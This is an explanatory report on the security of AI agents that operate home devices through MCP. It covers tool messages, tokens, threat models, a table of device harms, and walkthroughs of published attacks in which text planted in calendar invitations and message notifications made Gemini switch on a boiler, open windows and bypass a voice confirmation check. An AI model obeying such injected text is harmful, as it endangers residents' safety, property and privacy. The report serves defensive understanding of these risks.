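# Security risks of AI agents that control physical devices through MCP and similar tool protocols

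## How an AI agent operates a device through a tool server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, which are functions that other software provides. Some tools now switch lamps, set thermostats, search camera recordings or run machines. The main standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of rules for finding and calling them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceXAI among the companies that support it in some form. Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system that people run on their own hardware, gained an MCP server in 2025, and Google opened Google Home to outside agents through MCP in September 2026.

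A command sent this way passes through several programs, often from different companies, and each program accepts information it cannot fully check from the one before or after it. Even a harmless request shows where the programs rely on this unchecked information.

### One request, from the user to the lamp

Suppose a user types "turn off the hall lamp" into Claude, ChatGPT or OpenClaw. In MCP's vocabulary that application is the host: it runs the agent and connects it to tool servers. The host contains an MCP client, the piece of code that exchanges messages with a tool server. The tool server offers tools to the agent and passes its calls on to a device platform, the system that keeps track of a home's devices and sends them commands. The request then goes through these steps:

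1. The MCP client asks the tool server which tools it has, and the host places the reply in the model's input. This usually happens before the user types anything.
2. The user's sentence joins that input. The model, which can only produce output for the host to act on, writes a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The host picks up the request and may show it to the user first. Claude, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, asks for permission before it uses a Home Assistant tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool.
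4. The client sends the request to the tool server, together with a credential called an access token.
5. The server checks the token and the inputs and hands the command to the device platform.
6. The platform translates the command into the network or radio message that this particular lamp accepts, and the lamp switches off.
7. The server returns a result, the client passes it to the model, and the model writes something like "The hall lamp is off."

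The second step often takes more than one round, because the user says "the hall lamp" but the platform requires an identifier. Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026) lists the five tools on Google's server: `list_homes` for the layout of the home, `list_home_resources` for its devices and their attributes, `list_home_states` for their current state, `list_home_history` for past events, and `run_home_actions` for operating them. An agent using the server in a home for the first time would probably call `list_home_resources`, find the lamp in the reply, and then call `run_home_actions`.

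The closing sentence is only indirect evidence that the lamp is off. The model is paraphrasing text from the server, and that text reflects the platform's record of the lamp. The host never observes the lamp itself. If the platform marks the lamp as off as soon as it sends the command, without waiting for the lamp to report back, the user will read the same sentence even if the lamp is still on.

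Tool servers differ in who writes and runs them. Google operates the one for Google Home. In Home Assistant, the tool server and the device platform are the same program, running on the user's machine. Independent developers also write servers. pkg.go.dev's *go-google-home-mcp* (2026), published two months before Google's own server, runs on the user's computer, reaches Google's Nest devices through an older developer interface, and stores its sign-in credentials in a file on disk. In each case the model receives a list of tools, and the list's format does not show whether they come from a large company's service or version 0.0.1 of an unknown developer's program.

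### The messages

MCP messages use JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The entry below shows how a tool server might describe a lamp tool in its reply to a `tools/list` request. The tool is invented, but the structure follows the current specification.

```json
{
  "name": "turn_off_light",
  "title": "Turn off a light",
  "description": "Turns off one light. Call list_lights first to find its id.",
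  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "light_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the light"
      }
    },
    "required": ["light_id"]
  }
}
```

The model calls the tool by its `name`, and the `title` is a label for people to read. The model reads the `description` to learn what the tool does and, in this case, what to do beforehand. The `inputSchema` defines the inputs, here one required piece of text called `light_id`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, also allows optional annotations, hints about a tool's behaviour that a client must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

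When the model picks this tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "turn_off_light",
    "arguments": { "light_id": "hall_lamp" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0"
      },
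      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general convention for asking another program to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `method` gives the type of request, and `params` holds its content: the tool's `name`, the `arguments` that the model filled in, and a `_meta` block in which the client gives the protocol version, its own name and the optional features it supports. The client supplies this name itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity. The access token travels outside this JSON, in a header of the web request, so the model doesn't need to see it.

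The server's reply contains a `content` field, usually text, and an `isError` field. A failed call can matter as much as a successful one, because the Model Context Protocol tools page recommends that clients pass the error text to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Unlike a repeated weather lookup, a repeated command to a heater or garage door may cause a second physical action.

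Servers must validate the inputs they receive. The schema makes part of this easy, since a call without a `light_id` fails at once. But a schema can only test the form of a call, so requests to turn off the wrong lamp, or every lamp in the house one after another, would pass this check.

The specification also lets a server change its list of tools over time, and each list carries an expiry time, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A month after setup, the model may therefore receive a different tool description from the one the user saw.

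### Why everything the model reads is a possible instruction

A language model takes a single sequence as input. The host builds it from its own standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's words and the results of earlier calls. MCP results can include images and audio as well as text, and a model that accepts them encodes them into the same sequence. Developers label the pieces and train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text from a tool. This training makes the model more likely to treat the pieces differently, but it does not enforce the distinction, because no component inside the model checks whether an instruction came from a source that is allowed to give it.

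Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text where the user's own words go, for instance by typing into an assistant on a shared kitchen tablet. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the agent reads during its work, such as an email, a calendar entry, a log or a tool's result. The attacker then needs no access to the host, and the text can remain there until the agent reads it.

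A model that uses MCP cannot simply ignore every instruction that does not come from the user, because servers legitimately send instructions too. The invented lamp tool above includes an instruction to call another tool first, and Home Assistant supplies a ready-made prompt that explains to the AI application how to use its tools. The model has to follow such instructions to work properly, yet disregard a sentence of the same form when it appears in a device's name. The specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs. Software can strip forbidden characters from a reply reliably enough, but it has no comparable procedure for removing English sentences that a model might take as orders.

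### Access tokens and OAuth

The tool server also has to decide whose calls to accept. It does this by checking an access token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it access to certain devices, data and actions until it expires or is cancelled. The devices, data and actions that a token covers are its permission scope.

OAuth is the standard way to issue such tokens without giving the host the user's password. The host sends the user's browser to the platform's sign-in page, where the user logs in and agrees to the connection. The platform then sends the host a short-lived code, which the host exchanges for an access token. The MCP client attaches this token to every later call. Home Assistant's version adds PKCE, a one-time secret that the host creates at the start, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot exchange it for a token.

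MCP acquired these protections in stages. The first version, released in 2024, had no common authorization scheme. The project's March 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists a new authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. Its June 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) adds a requirement that clients state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain a token meant for another. Since July 2026, clients must also verify which sign-in service issued a code before they redeem it. Engadget nonetheless reports that experts see the lack of enforced authentication as one of MCP's serious flaws, and a server's operator can still run it without authentication.

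Even a perfectly guarded token shows only that the user connected this agent to this platform at some point. When the request to turn off the lamp arrives, the server cannot determine whether it came from the user, a mistake by the model, or a sentence in somebody's email, because the token is valid in all three cases.

### The specification and who governs it

MCP revisions are named by date, and the current one as of November 2026 is 2026-07-28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the fifth release. In November, the maintainers announced in Model Context Protocol's *Posts* that they would publish a new version every six months and were aiming to release the next on 30 March 2027.

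The main change in this revision is that each request now stands alone. Under the earlier rules, a client opened with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session number that the client repeated in every later message. The maintainers removed both (Model Context Protocol, 2026), mainly so that any copy of a server can handle any request. To connect one call with the next, a server now has to give out an explicit label and receive it back as an ordinary argument. For security, the server should check the caller's authorization against that label every time. The new version also copies the tool's name into a header of the web request, so a gateway between the client and the server can refuse a particular tool without opening the message.

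In 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, *21 posts tagged mcp*). Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) sign *The New MCP Roadmap* as the project's two Lead Maintainers. A group of Core Maintainers decides which proposals enter a release, and working groups prepare many of them. These groups control the text of the standard, but much of its text on safety is advice. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call, so a host that never asks for approval still complies.

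The standard's maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits. This figure is only a rough guide to how many people use the standard, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

### What an agent adds to a voice command or an app

Remote control of devices such as lamps predates AI agents. In a conventional voice assistant, a developer decides in advance which phrases trigger which actions, and in an app, each button has a fixed function. Failures in both are uneventful. For example, if a voice assistant doesn't recognize a phrase, it responds with an apology and no device moves.

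The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. If a user asks to switch off the "hall lamp" and no device has that name, the agent may switch off "entrance light" instead. This is usually what the user wanted. This flexibility lets an agent act on requests that nobody planned for, but it also means the agent may act on a misunderstanding of a request.

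The agent also chains calls. Asked to make the house look occupied during a holiday, it might read the dates from a calendar, look up when the lights normally go on, and issue dozens of commands over two weeks. No developer wrote that sequence, and no one tested it. Google's published examples are milder but also open-ended. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an agent that uses footage from several cameras to summarize what the children did when they came home, and one that counts the week's loads of laundry. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, cited in Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa*, had Claude set up Home Assistant for her and found that it handled troubleshooting and new automations easily. She thinks the real shift is that agents now have access to the home's underlying data and control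 layer, which matters far more than switching a light.

The number of tools is a poor guide to how much an agent can do. A separate project for Home Assistant, homeassistant-ai's *Tool Explorer*, lists 84 tools in 27 categories, while Google has five. But one of Google's tools, `run_home_actions`, is general-purpose and can operate a whole house of devices.

The most important difference for security is probably that a host can connect to many tool servers at once, so an agent can have home tools alongside others. Google's *New* (2026), a notice to developers dated 1 May, announced the public preview of a Workspace MCP server, which gives agents access to Google's office software. If a user connects both this server and a home server, the agent can read office documents and operate the house in one session. The protocol keeps the two servers' messages separate on the network, but the contents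 of both enter the model's input. A sentence that came in through the office tools can therefore influence a call to the home tools, which could not happen with a voice assistant limited to a fixed list of phrases.

Some newer assistants from the platform companies, such as Gemini for Home, also use language models, so not all of this is specific to MCP. But in those products one company chooses the model, the tools and the devices' interface, and can test them together. With MCP, the user assembles the parts, quite possibly in a combination nobody has tried before.

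### Availability on the large home platforms

Google announced its server, Home MCP, on 16 September 2026. Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, reports that Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw, Google's own Antigravity and any other agent that can call MCP tools can connect to it. Early access is available in English to US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month or $200 a year. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* described the rollout as a matter of weeks. Google's own assistant, Gemini for Home, continues alongside Home MCP.

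The setup is laborious for a consumer product. The user creates a project in Google Cloud, enables the Home API, configures an OAuth consent screen, obtains a client ID and secret, and enters the correct return address for the chosen agent. Google suggests letting the agent do this configuration, which means the agent arranges its own access to the house. Constantin noticed that the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test system, a sign of how early the release was. Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". The platform blocks some sensitive actions, such as unlocking doors, and the user can withdraw an agent's access at any time in the Google Home app or on the Google account page.

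Home Assistant requires no subscription for its MCP server and publishes instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The user copies a web address from the settings into the AI application and logs in. The address offers all groups of tools by default, but the owner can choose which to include. Claude connects from Anthropic's cloud even when the user works in the desktop program, so the home system must be reachable from the internet, whereas Codex can use an address on the local network. A second MCP integration lets Home Assistant's own assistant call tools from outside services.

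Amazon, Apple and Samsung pair their platforms with their own assistants, Alexa, Siri and Bixby, but differ in how they give outside software access. Amazon built its smart-home interface mainly so that device makers could connect their products to Alexa, whereas Home MCP lets outside agents reach devices. Apple's HomeKit lets an app on the owner's Apple device control accessories once the owner agrees, so an outside agent would need to go through such an app. Samsung's SmartThings has a web interface that accepts access tokens, and an independent developer can put an MCP server in front of it, much as others did for Nest. It is uncertain whether any of the three companies had its own home MCP server by late 2026.

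## The threat model: who can cause harm, by what route, and to whom

A threat model describes what needs protection, who could damage it and where they could get in. Engineers usually write one before they choose safeguards, since a measure that stops one attacker may do nothing about another. A home agent's threat model has to include people who never come near the house and cases in which nobody meant any harm, because a valid access token doesn't show what prompted a command.

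### What needs protection

The main assets in a home are the physical safety of the people in it, their property, control over who enters, and information about who is there and when. *AegisMCP* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for homes that run on MCP, lists more technical assets: the safety of locks, sirens and cameras, private data such as configurations and snapshots, and the integrity of the tool catalogue. The agent uses the catalogue to choose actions, so a false entry can endanger any of the other assets.

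An agent can cause harm by failing to act. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, recorded short household scenes and tested whether models that take in video or sound could tell a real command or emergency from everything else going on. In one scene, someone staged a fall that called for an alarm. All nine model configurations failed to raise it, including those that almost never acted when they shouldn't. A single staged fall can't establish a failure rate, but it shows why refusing when in doubt isn't automatically safe in a home.

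### Who can cause harm

An attacker who only sends content remotely needs the least access. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) assumes this attacker can publish a web page, post from an ordinary account, or influence a document that a tool later fetches, but cannot change the MCP server, the client or the model. The attacker also doesn't need to control the service that delivers the text, such as the search engine that finds a planted sentence or the calendar that receives a malicious invitation. Checking that the calendar service is genuine therefore doesn't protect against the invitation.

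A malicious tool author has more direct access to the agent. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), this attacker runs an entire MCP server, can change every part of its tools, and can advertise the server through a public directory. The attacker cannot control the model or tamper with what the user types. The user has to install the server, but after that its tool descriptions reach the model without further deception.

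Someone who steals an access token can send calls straight to the tool server without deceiving the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help against them. What the thief can do depends on the token. The independent Home Assistant server ha-mcp, from the homeassistant-ai project, asks for an administrator's token during setup. Its developers warn that a long-lived token made on the owner's own account works from anywhere if it leaks, and they suggest a separate account restricted to local access as the safer choice. Their simplest option for remote access uses a secret web address as the credential, so a thief can use a copied address like a stolen password.

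Another household member may already know the Wi-Fi password, be able to speak within range of the microphones, and sometimes have access to the owner's unlocked phone. A housemate or a controlling partner could use a shared agent to find out when somebody came home, without breaking into anything. Access to the home network alone can also be enough. GitLab's *GHSA-q855-8rh5-jfgq* (2026) describes a flaw that left ha-mcp's settings and policy pages open to anyone who could reach one of its network ports.

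People in the room can also trigger an action by accident. Of the 19 scenarios that Zhang and colleagues wrote, seven involve speech meant for someone else, three involve a television or a screen, and one involves occupants who want different things. The team counts these as a form of prompt injection even when nobody is attacking, because the agent makes the same error of treating something it perceived as an order.

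The remaining actor is the agent itself. Even when no one has tampered with its input or tools, it can pick the wrong device or misjudge a request, and this can overheat a heater just as an attack can.

### The trust boundaries between the user and the device

A trust boundary is a point where information passes from one party's control to another's, so that the receiver can no longer assume it is correct or honest. A command to a lamp crosses several:

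1. Between the user and the host. The host treats typed or spoken words as the user's, although a child, a guest or a television may have produced them.
2. Between outside material and the model's input. Tool descriptions, emails, device names and the results of earlier calls all enter here.
3. Between the model and the host. The model's request may have perfect form and still be dangerous, and the host decides whether to send it.
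4. Between the host and the tool server. The server accepts any well-formed call that carries a valid access token.
5. Between the tool server and the device platform. The server often presents a credential of its own. When owners put ha-mcp behind an outside sign-in service, for instance, everyone who signs in shares the server's Home Assistant credentials, so Home Assistant cannot apply one limit to a parent and another to a child.
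6. Between the platform and the device. The command travels over the home network or by radio, and a simple device obeys whatever the platform sends.
7. Between the device and the room. The device acts on whatever is in front of it, and sensors send a partial account back.

One request can cross the second boundary repeatedly. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of an MCP application into eight stages. It identifies instructions hidden in a service's output as a threat at four of them: when the client asks for the available tools, when it sends the combined prompt to the model, when it runs a tool, and when it assembles the final prompt. A filter that only checks the user's message would miss the hidden instructions at all four stages.

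Most work on MCP goes no further than the tool server, so the last two boundaries get little attention. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) covers them for a ground robot. In its design, a nearby server gathers the operator's instructions, camera images and sensor data, sends them to a language model in the cloud, and turns the model's plan into commands for the robot. The researchers draw one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, and find six places where data crosses them. At each crossing they apply STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

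An attacker on the wireless link to the machine can record a valid command and replay it later, when it is no longer safe. For example, a garage door's "close" command could be recorded while the doorway is clear and replayed when a cyclist is underneath. An attacker can also alter the reports that the machine sends back over the link. The planner may then record a failed action as successful and plan its next step on that basis.

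Text from outside services can also shape an agent's plan by a route the operator cannot see. A cloud model may call these services while composing its answer, using tools that its provider runs, and the operator's own software has no record of those calls. A home agent with built-in web search would be in much the same position, since the device platform would receive a command with no trace of the web page that led to it.

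Nagaraja and colleagues trace three complete attack chains that end in unsafe movement. The first starts with an operator's malicious instruction, the second with text placed in front of a camera, and the third with a poisoned tool result. In the first, no component between the operator's screen and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. Each component checks only the form of what it receives before passing it on, so the only safeguard is the model's training, which the attack is designed to defeat. They also find no tamper-evident logs anywhere in the design, so after an accident the operator could not establish whether the instruction, the model, a sensor or the network was to blame.

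The researchers analyzed a design on paper. They based each chain on at least one published attack but did not run the chains on a physical robot. The safety check is missing from the architecture they chose to model, but Google Home has at least one such check, since it refuses to unlock doors whatever the agent plans. The finding applies best to platforms that pass on every well-formed command.

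### Devices and their worst plausible outcomes

So far there is little direct evidence of what an attacker can do to a home through a language model. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used planted messages to make Google's Gemini assistants operate lights, a boiler and a window and stream video of the user over Zoom. They did this in their own accounts, through Gemini's built-in tools, before Google opened its home platform to MCP. Google has since added defences. In the table, "demonstrated" refers to these experiments, and "reasoned" marks an outcome inferred from what the device does, with no published demonstration cited here. The times are estimates and would vary with the house.

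| Device | Worst plausible outcome | How soon someone must notice | Reversible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Someone falls on a dark staircase | Seconds | The light, yes; an injury, no | Switching lights demonstrated; the fall reasoned |
| Thermostat | Pipes freeze, or a frail resident becomes dangerously cold or hot | Hours | The setting, yes; the damage, partly | Reasoned |
| Oven or heater on a smart plug | Fire | Minutes | No | Switching on a boiler demonstrated; the fire reasoned |
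| Water valve | A flood, if there is an open pipe or hose behind it | Minutes to hours | The valve, yes; water damage, partly | Reasoned |
| Garage door | The door closes on a person, or lets in a thief | Seconds for a person underneath; minutes for a thief | The door, yes; injury or theft, no | Opening a window demonstrated; garage door reasoned |
| Lock | An intruder enters while people are asleep | Before the intruder arrives | The bolt, yes; what follows, no | Reasoned; Google Home blocks unlocking |
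| Camera | A stranger watches the residents or learns that they are out | Before the first image leaves the house | No, because nobody can recall a copy | Streaming the user through Zoom demonstrated; home camera reasoned |
| Speaker | A false alarm persuades someone to leave the house or open the door | Seconds to minutes | The message, yes; what people did, no | Reasoned |

A speaker could also cause harm. Constantin lists, among the uses that Google's early testers built, an agent that announces through a Google Home speaker that it has finished a task. Residents are used to believing that speaker, and the same function could deliver a false warning about gas.

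The times assume that somebody can notice the problem. When the family is on holiday, a heater that needs attention within minutes may get none for a week, and an attacker who can read the home's history can choose that week to attack. This makes it hard to call any device harmless based on its type. A smart plug can look the same to the agent whether it powers a lamp or a fan heater, and only the person who plugged in the heater knows about the change.

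### What changes when a tool moves something

Changes to software can usually be undone, but physical damage may be permanent. ha-mcp automatically backs up configuration edits, so an owner can restore an automation that the agent has spoiled, but a backup can't repair a kitchen damaged by fire. In the table, the device itself is almost always easy to reset, and the permanent loss is in the room around it. Nassi and colleagues account for this in their severity scale by scoring financial, operational, safety and privacy harm separately and keeping the highest score. Turning a light on or off is a minor operational harm because anyone can reverse it, while opening a window is a severe safety harm because a burglar could climb in.

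Physical devices also affect people who never agreed to the agent's use. Only the account holder completes the OAuth sign-in, but the devices may also record children, a visiting friend, the cleaner and a neighbour who walks past the doorbell camera. Their images and movements may then travel to the company that runs the model, and Nagaraja and colleagues note that such a provider may keep scene descriptions where the operator cannot see them. According to the newsletter *Agents At The Door*, Google lets an agent use familiar-face data from Nest cameras only after a household manager gives separate authorization. A visiting friend whose face the camera recognizes has no part in that decision.

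Read access to devices can do harm even if an agent never controls them. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* gives "What happened while I was out?" as a question that an agent could answer from Google's logs of past events. A burglar would want to know whether anyone is home. Lights that stay off, a thermostat at its away setting and a washing machine that hasn't run since Friday suggest an empty house, though none of these readings looks sensitive by itself. Chrome (2026) notes more generally, in a page for developers of browser-agent tools, that even a read-only tool can reveal information about a user.

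Security teams already treat the disclosure of some home readings as serious. In a June 2026 advisory, Home Assistant assigned a severity score of 7.6 ("High") to a flaw that let anyone on the local network see the switch states and zone layout of Konnected alarm panels without logging in. Connecting an agent in read-only mode removes the risk of fire and flood, but leaves most of the risk that a burglar will use the readings to time a break-in.

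### Who must stop an injected command

Suppose the model wrongly treats a sentence in an email as an order, and the agent sends the tool server a request to switch on a heater. Several parties could refuse the request, but the published positions of three of them, taken together, don't ensure that any of the three would.

The developers of ha-mcp make the client, meaning the AI application that connects to their server, responsible for dealing with attacks that trick the model inside it. A copy of ha-mcp's *Security Policy*, held in a fork (a separately kept copy of the project's code), classes any client that has the secret address or has completed the OAuth sign-in as a trusted principal. *homeassistant-ai/ha-mcp*, a third party's security scan of the original project, reproduces other parts of the same threat model. Those parts treat the local network as a trusted zone in standard mode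 and describe one sandbox, an enclosure for running code, as protection against accidents but not against an adversary.

Their reason is that defending against a compromised client would amount to defending against a malicious user who holds the owner's Home Assistant token. This is reasonable because the server receives a tool name and some inputs, but has no access to the email or conversation that led to them. Promising to detect injection without that context would mislead users.

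The comparison with a stolen token is weaker, though, in the installation that the project recommends, where the server keeps the administrator's token and a remote client holds only a secret address or a login. Every command has to go through ha-mcp, which could refuse some of them even without information about why the client sent them. It offers a read-only mode, switches for individual tools, and policies that require a user's approval. These controls provide a check that doesn't depend on the model, but the owner has to turn them on and otherwise relies on the client.

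Chrome (2026) offers security advice to makers of clients for WebMCP, a related system through which websites offer tools to agents in the browser. The advice names two routes of attack: tool definitions that contain hidden instructions, and legitimate tools whose results include text written by others, such as user comments. Chrome considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model because a language model's output is probabilistic. This argument doesn't depend on browsers, so it applies equally to an agent connected to a home server.

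Chrome still expects agent developers to add safeguards, mainly in ordinary software around the model. They should cap the amount of tool output the agent accepts, limit it to the websites the task requires, and ask the user to confirm actions. They should also assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly indicate otherwise. As a second layer, Chrome suggests marking untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, scanning that text for attacks, and having another model compare each planned call with the user's original request. These measures lower the odds of a bad action, but Chrome keeps them separate from the fixed rules because it classes them as probabilistic.

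Chrome also asks tool builders to label results that contain outside content and to mark tools whose effects are serious or irreversible, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Its examples are booking travel and transferring money. A tool that starts an oven would fit the same category, but its author may not know that it controls an oven.

Google, which owns a device platform, warns users of undesired behaviour and advises them to read the developer policies and terms of service before connecting an agent. Digital Trends attributes this advice to Taylor Lehman, the product manager responsible. Google probably gives it because it doesn't choose or test the agents that connect, and cannot vouch for how each one handles a hostile email. Google still blocks unlocking for all agents, including careful ones, so not everything depends on the user's judgement.

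Each party's position is reasonable from its own standpoint, but the heater may still come on while the user, who accepted a warning months ago, is asleep. ha-mcp accepts the call because the client is authenticated. The client's model has misread the email, an error that no developer can rule out, according to Chrome. If the user has told the host to always allow the tool, the host doesn't ask for confirmation.

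Part of the difficulty is that no one party has all the relevant information. The host can record that an email entered the session shortly before the command, but it may have the heater listed only as "plug 3". The platform can identify the plug it is switching but has no information about the email. The person who plugged in the heater knows that it is next to a curtain but has not been asked about its location.

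A Home Assistant user, announcing *Mesa-core* on the project's forum, similarly complained that an agent "has no idea which devices are safe to touch". Mesa-core is a software library that any tool server can build in. Given a device and an action, it returns whether the action is allowed, needs the user's consent, or is forbidden. Because the library makes this decision instead of the agent, an injected sentence can't directly influence it. The check would work even against a thief with a valid token, provided the thief had to go through that server. Someone still has to record that plug 3 is a heater, and update the record when the heater moves to another room.

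## Prompt injection through messages, cameras, microphones and device data

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated an attack much like the hypothetical email that switches on a heater. They put instructions for Google's Gemini in the titles of meeting invitations, and the assistant then turned on a boiler, opened windows and switched on lights. A later attack reached the same devices through message notifications.

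### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

The attacker in this study needs a laptop and the victim's email address. They have no access to the victim's account, no knowledge of Gemini's internals and no training in machine learning. They send a meeting invitation, an email or a shared document, and wait for the victim to ask Gemini about it.

A Google Calendar setting determines whether an invitation reaches the calendar. The calendar can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The researchers assume that most people keep the default. They also point out Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. That option also wouldn't stop every attacker the researchers consider, since they include a spouse, a boss and a former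 friend.

At the time, Gemini consisted of several agents. An orchestrator model handled the conversation with the user, planned the task and called specialized agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Google isolated the agents in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working context was private. But each agent returned its output to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's output included event titles.

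The boiler demonstration used this opening:

1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title contains instructions to the assistant.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events, and the Calendar agent returns the titles to the orchestrator.
3. Gemini lists the events. The boiler is still off.
4. The user thanks Gemini.
5. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler.

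The attacks on the windows and lights followed the same sequence with a different command. The researchers filmed their attacks working on Google's live products but give no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which sorts attacks of this kind into stages, notes that a variant streaming the victim's video isn't guaranteed to work, because the planted text takes effect only if a question about the calendar retrieves it.

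### Why a "thank you" looked like permission

Google's barriers made it hard for the Calendar agent's output to trigger the Google Home agent immediately, so the attackers tied the action to a later reply that the user was likely to give anyway. This technique, called delayed tool invocation, comes from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

When the user replies, Gemini begins a new turn, and the latest message in it comes from the user. The model has to use the earlier conversation to interpret a short reply. If an assistant has just offered to dim the lights, for example, "yes" should dim them. But in the attack, the earlier conversation also contains the stranger's text, which gives the user's thanks a meaning the user is unaware of.

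Software that only checks whether the user spoke just before a command would allow the boiler to be turned on. To block the command, the software would need to record that the instruction to use the boiler came from a calendar entry, and keep that record until the user's next message.

### The fourteen scenarios and their risk scores

The study describes 14 attack scenarios in five classes against Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. It reports experiments for 11 of them. For the other three, marked with an asterisk, it either argues that the attack would work or relies on someone else's demonstration.

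| Threat class | What the planted text does | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers within one conversation | Abusive messages (high); spam (medium); phishing* (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Leaves a false entry in Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation* (low) |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the same agent that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
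| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different agent | Opening windows (critical); turning on a boiler (high); switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium); locating the user (high); streaming video through Zoom (critical); stealing meeting titles (very high); stealing email subjects (critical); a self-spreading worm* (critical) |

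Each rating combines impact with likelihood in a grid adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of the four kinds of harm described earlier. Opening a window is rated critical because someone could photograph the resident through it, which the researchers consider more harmful than a possible burglary.

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks score 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, since an attacker can prepare one on a laptop within a day and send it at any time. By the researchers' definitions, they score 2 for expertise, for needing an email address and for relying on something users often do. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Taking one point off any one factor would lower the label to "likely", but every scenario rated high or above would keep a rating of high or above.

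"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to attempt. None of the six factors measures how many people attempt such attacks or how often the model obeys the planted text, so the rating is not a forecast.

The researchers' main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their list has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. The published figure matches 11 out of 15, probably because their summary table gives video streaming two rows. Without the three scenarios that they didn't run themselves, the count is 8 out of 11, which is also 73%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

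### Google's fixes and the second attack

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025 to Google, which asked for 90 days to develop its defences. In a statement reproduced in the study, Google lists three main changes. Gemini now asks the user to confirm more of its risky operations, including device control. It handles suspicious web addresses more strictly. A content classifier, a separate model trained to spot malicious instructions, filters what Gemini reads. Google tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google calls the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, although the experiments ran on products in public use.

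Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain with their own proposed defences, which partly overlap with Google's. These defences include keeping agents' contexts separate and requiring confirmation whenever an operation uses outside data. With all of them in place, no scenario scored above medium risk. This result depends on the assumption that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialized processors and up to a year of preparation.

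Google's actual defences were easier to bypass. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a second attack from SafeBreach, the security company where one of the original authors worked. This time the injected text arrived in a message notification. Gemini's voice assistant can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS and other apps, so anyone able to send the user a message could place text in the conversation.

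The old delay technique failed in every attempt. By trial and error, the researcher found that Gemini would still open a window if it first asked the user and the user said yes. He inferred that Google's check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output. The new attack therefore made Gemini ask a harmless question along with one about the window, which it put in a form the user wouldn't hear or wouldn't understand. The user answered the harmless question, and the check matched that answer to the question about the window.

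With this method, SafeBreach again controlled windows, a boiler and lights. It also made Gemini save a false memory and schedule a daily task, which had not been possible in the first study. The saved memory belongs to the user's account, so text that arrived on a phone could affect Gemini on a smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped it. SecurityWeek gives the same dates. The second attack casts doubt on the assumption that bypassing layered defences takes a well-equipped specialist, although it didn't face the full set of defences that Nassi and colleagues had proposed. It also exposes a weakness in asking for consent by voice, because a confirmation protects the user only if the question they hear is the one the software records.

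### Which steps carry over to MCP

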